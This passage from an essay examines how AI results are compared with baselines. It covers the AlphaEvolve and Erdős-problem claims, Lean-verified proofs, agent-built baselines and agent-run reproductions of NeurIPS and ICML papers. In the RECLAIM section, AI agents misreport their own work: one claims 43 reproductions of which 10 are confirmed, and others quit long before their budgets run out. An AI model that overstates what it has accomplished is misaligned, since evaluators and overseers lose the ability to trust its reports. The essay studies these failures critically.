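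DeepMind's baseline of 49 multiplications was correct under this rule, and specialists may well have taken "this setting" to include it. But the announcement didn't state the rule, so other readers had no way to know that without it AlphaEvolve was two multiplications behind rather than one ahead.

Counting only multiplications also leaves out part of the work. The forum post counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's. On large blocks, additions take little time compared with multiplications, but on a single 4-by-4 matrix of numbers, the extra additions could easily take more time than doing one fewer multiplication saves. Mathematicians have since found a method with 48 multiplications that uses only rational coefficients, so the square root of −1 is unnecessary.

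### Ten problems marked "open"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Futurism's *Do the Math* reports, and made progress on 11 others.

The baseline in this case was the word "open" on Bloom's site. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports Bloom's explanation that the word means only that Bloom has not seen a solution. Bloom replied to Weil's post that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

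A mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and received a reference to a published solution. The mathematician and a colleague at OpenAI then used ChatGPT to look for lost solutions to other problems. They knew this was a literature search, but someone else mistakenly described the results as solutions to unsolved problems.

Some critics also overstated their case. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own, but by Bloom's account it had found the references. This was useful because Bloom, who knows the list best, had missed them.

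Anyone could have seen beforehand that the site's "open" label was unreliable. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some had been solved years earlier. An outdated "open" label, like an outdated leaderboard, can only make an agent's results look better than they are.

AI systems did later solve Erdős problems themselves. For January 2026, the Lean FRO, which develops the proof assistant Lean, lists computer-checked proofs, produced by people and AI together, of Erdős problems that had been open.

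### Proofs that need no record

In the AlphaEvolve and Erdős cases, the mathematics was right and only the claim of novelty was wrong. Anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out its formulas, and Winograd's 1968 work does not change whether the method is correct. By contrast, Sakana's fake kernels did not do what the company said they did.

AI has since proved much larger results whose truth doesn't depend on a baseline, above all the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

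1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

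In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checkers also avoided the kind of fault that Sakana had by working on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. A proof also covers every case, unlike a kernel test, which covers only the inputs someone chose to try.

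A faulty record could still have affected the claim to be first, but nobody would have overlooked an earlier proof of such a famous conjecture. Credit can be less clear even for a famous problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully stated in Lean. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described contacts with OpenAI and related progress that built on other mathematicians' work. Stating the results in Lean doesn't show who contributed which idea.

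### Errors that nobody reports

These three cases illustrate how a comparison can go wrong, but not how often it happens. The errors came to light because the companies were well known and the evidence was public. Sakana had released its kernels, and Bloom happened to see a post about the site. If Sakana had published only its average speed-up, the outside user would have had nothing to test.

Corrections also tend to lower claimed results rather than raise them. People enjoy disproving an impressive result, but few would check a modest one to show that the agent had done better than reported. METR found a result that was too low when it tested models on KernelBench. The benchmark's developers had spent less than a dollar per task and got an average speed-up of 1.05 from the best of several models, while METR got 1.81 from the same models with a better scaffold and more attempts. No one had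 to retract the 1.05 figure, although it greatly understated what the models could do.

Estimating how often results need correcting requires checking every result in a set, including those that look fine. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this for KernelBench. They found that the stricter tests affected 11.6% of the problems, while the faster reference mainly affected a different group, which made up 21.2%. A comparable figure for companies' announcements would require checking a random sample of them, including those nobody has disputed.

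## Agents that rerun papers and build baselines

Checking every reference score in a benchmark takes more work than most evaluators can take on. Much of that work is routine engineering, which agents already do, so researchers have begun using agents to build missing baselines and rerun published experiments.

### A baseline in thirty minutes

Ellington and colleagues tested how closely an agent's quick baseline could match a published neural network. Their 36 prediction tasks, such as estimating how well a molecule dissolves or how strongly a drug binds to a protein, came from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs and notes on the task, then wrote one script. The script could run once, for up to 30 minutes on four CPUs, with no GPU, internet access or pretrained networks.

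They scored the result by its *simple baseline strength*, which is the baseline's gain over a trivial predictor divided by the published method's gain over the same predictor. A trivial predictor ignores the inputs or follows a fixed rule, such as always giving the average of the training data. In one task, the program has to find the places on a protein where a cell attaches phosphate groups. Guessing scores 0.5 and the published network scores 0.95, so a baseline that scored 0.90 would have a strength of 0.40/0.45, or 89%.

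The agent made five separate attempts at each task, and Ellington and colleagues used the median of the five. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published method.

The baselines were cheap, but not all of them were simple. The instructions called for a "reasonable" model. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were common, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used the neural-network library PyTorch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deep learning was unnecessary for these tasks.

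A baseline with a strength near 100% can still be much less accurate than the published method. On a task about carbon-chain energies, the trivial predictor has a typical error of 11.2 and the published network 0.25. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of 0.80, about three times the network's, which could make it useless to a chemist.

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, nearly all because of ordinary programming mistakes. Ellington and colleagues left these attempts out of the medians. Counting them as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6% but doesn't change the overall median.

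In at least 23 of the tasks, the notes also included the published score. The score doesn't reveal the test answers, and the agent had only a single run, so it couldn't keep adjusting its program until it matched the score. A bigger worry is that Opus 5 may have seen some of the datasets during training. In another experiment on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 when the agent had the full paper and all the data, but only 0.17 when it had the abstract and the test inputs without any training data. An agent that had memorised the answers should have done much better than 0.17.

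The agent needed the data far more than the paper, since its median strength was still 0.82 without any text from the paper. But a single missing instruction could ruin a baseline. On a task that involved predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle signals, the notes specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The agent's strength was 1.01 with those notes and 0.15 without them, even though it had the full paper. Anyone who saw only the second result would have concluded that the published network was far better than a simple alternative.

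### An agent's win or a missing baseline

A company could cite the 12 tasks on which the baseline matched or beat the network as evidence that its agent had outdone work in leading journals with half an hour of computing. A critic of those journals could use the same tasks to argue that a third of the papers lacked a proper baseline. Both could be true of the same task. But if the winning script is a routine use of gradient-boosted trees, the original researchers could have run it themselves, and the agent has shown speed and competence rather than a new idea.

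Earlier results make the critic's reading plausible. Ellington and colleagues cite studies in which none of seven deep-learning models beat simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, one-layer linear models beat Transformers on nine time-series datasets, and tree-based methods beat neural networks on medium-sized tables of data. People produced these results, like the reruns of recommender systems, without agents.

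A control arm would help separate the two readings. An evaluator could give the same data and 30 minutes to AutoGluon, an existing program that tries many standard models and combines them. If AutoGluon also matched the published scores on those 12 tasks, the agent would have contributed little beyond loading the data correctly. If AutoGluon fell well short, the evaluator could read the agent's scripts to see what the agent did differently.

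The evaluator would also have to rerun the published networks on the same test data. Ellington and colleagues used the scores from the papers. For 13 tasks, they compared a baseline tested on one split of the data with a single published score for a method tested on several splits. An easy split could explain a narrow win for the baseline. The original researchers may also have tuned their networks for much longer than 30 minutes, so a baseline given as much time might do better still. On the nine tasks, letting the agent revise its script for five hours raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

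Even with such reruns, 12 of 36 would not be a reliable way to estimate how many papers lack a good baseline, because the researchers included only papers with public data and a task they could reconstruct, and they stopped once they had a set that covered enough fields and journals.

A strong baseline is useful evidence even if nobody trusts the agent that built it, because a script that scores 0.95 on hidden answers with little compute shows that such a score is possible. A weak baseline shows only that one attempt went badly, so agents are better at showing that a reference score is too low than that it is too high. For a benchmark such as DeltaML-Bench, an evaluator could have an agent tune only the settings of each published method, check the result on fresh data, and raise the reference score wherever the tuned version did better.

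### Rerunning a hundred papers

To show that a reference score is too high, someone has to try to reproduce it and fail. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents could reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose one target result in advance and set a tolerance for matching it. The target came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. Depending on the paper, the agents had up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Another language model graded each run from its logs and output files instead of relying on the agent's report.

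| What the original authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Each agent tried each paper only once, so the difference between 41% and 27% could be due to chance. DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12% on papers without code is probably too large to be due to chance. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 runs succeeded.

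Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best current agents might do considerably better. Training on this kind of work also seems to help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to replicate papers, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not been trained on.

The agents' own reports did not reliably show which results they had reproduced. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek claimed 19, but the grader confirmed 27. An evaluator who relied on these reports would have accepted many unconfirmed reference scores from MiniMax-M2.7 and doubted sound ones from DeepSeek.

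### The agent's fault or the paper's

Many of the failures in RECLAIM were clearly the agent's fault. In 63 runs, the agent rewrote a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Unsuccessful runs used on average only 29% of their computing budget, so most agents stopped long before they had to. In other cases the hardware was part of the problem, because some software packages were not available for the cluster's type of processor. For seven papers, the files released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

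The hardest cases to interpret are the 76 runs in which the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the target. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the random seed or hardware may have changed the result, or the published number may have come from a lucky run. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines.

A failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a paper when the agent is better at reproducing sound results. Suppose that 20 of 100 published results are wrong and that nobody can reproduce them. An agent that reproduces 40% of the 80 sound results will fail on 48 of those and on all 20 wrong ones, so only 29% of its failures involve wrong results. If it reproduces 90% of the sound results, it fails on 8 of them, and the share rises to 71%. At the success rates in RECLAIM, a single failed run is weak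 evidence against a reference score.

Papers often leave out what a rerun needs. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Of these papers, 87% had released code, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8%. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it raised and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect. A result with missing code may still be correct, since the authors may have forgotten to upload a script.

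Asking the authors can settle some of these cases. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes doing this for 36 papers before publication. Each paper's authors filled in a checklist saying which command produces each table or figure and what might prevent a rerun, such as private data or a very long experiment. The agent's checks were unsuccessful for 85 of 133 tables and figures, but in 68 of those cases it found no reason to ask the authors for an explanation or a repair. It did find a reason to ask in three of the 48 successful checks. For instance, a script can run without errors but only print numbers that the authors saved earlier.

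It would help to know how often a competent person succeeds. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That is about four times the best agent's 15% on papers without code, but the two samples are very different. Raff's papers date from 1984 to 2017, when experiments were usually smaller. Some of their authors had probably released code that Raff chose not to use, whereas this part of RECLAIM contains only papers without released code, whose authors may also describe their methods less fully. Someone with more time or different expertise might have reproduced some of the 93 papers that Raff could not.

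### Two thousand papers in nineteen days

In July 2026, the company Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, set out to reproduce the major claims of every paper accepted that year at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*). Anyone could direct a coding agent at a paper and publish a log of the agent's experiments. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers.

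Abid reports 35,908 claims. That is 16 per paper but only 5.3 per log, which matches the average in the winning entrant's logs, so the total probably counts a claim again each time someone tested it. The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible by its verdicts. In 23% of the papers (about 510), at least one claim was false or in dispute.

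Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every verdict that a claim was false, but there appears to be no public count of how many held up. Among those that did, Abid mentions findings of a flawed theorem, a training formula that differed between a paper and its code, and an evaluation distorted by meaningless filler text. The papers' authors confirmed several of the findings and began corrections. Other verdicts were wrong, including one that Dong and colleagues say the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units. The 23% therefore can't be used to estimate how many papers contain a false claim.

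Different agents often reached opposite verdicts on the same claim. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second in the challenge, another user counted 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked both true and false. ProCreations had 267 "false" verdicts, and for 142 of those claims another participant's log had received a "true" verdict.

One such disagreement was about a mathematical statement that covers values of a setting up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested exactly 2/3 and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent found that the statement held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logs because the evidence in each supported its conclusion. If the first agent calculated correctly, the statement is false as written, even if it holds for smaller values.

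Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for either fully confirming or fully refuting a claim, which removed the usual incentive to report only successes. But the leaderboard ranked people by total points, and the winner submitted 363 logs in 19 days, or about 19 a day, which left little time to check any of them by hand.

Small-scale tests earned one point, and some barely addressed the paper. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a method for generating text faster by splitting the work between a local device and the cloud. The agent gave a Claude model ten math problems and counted how many it solved, which does not measure speed. These results were labeled toy-scale in the log.

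The company SAI ran a slower audit of the 168 ICML papers chosen for oral presentation. Its agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims for 34 papers and more than 80% for only eight. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives these counts out of 105 completed papers, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives them out of 92 papers with at least five claims to check. Four papers depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can rerun those experiments, whether or not the published numbers were right.

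SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing a paper at about $8,900, while an average run in RECLAIM cost $12, partly because RECLAIM tests one inexpensive result per paper, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. At $12 a run, trying once to reproduce each of DeltaML-Bench's 48 published scores would cost about $600. At RECLAIM's success rates, most attempts would probably fail, and a person would then have to read the logs to decide whether to retry, ask the authors or drop the task.
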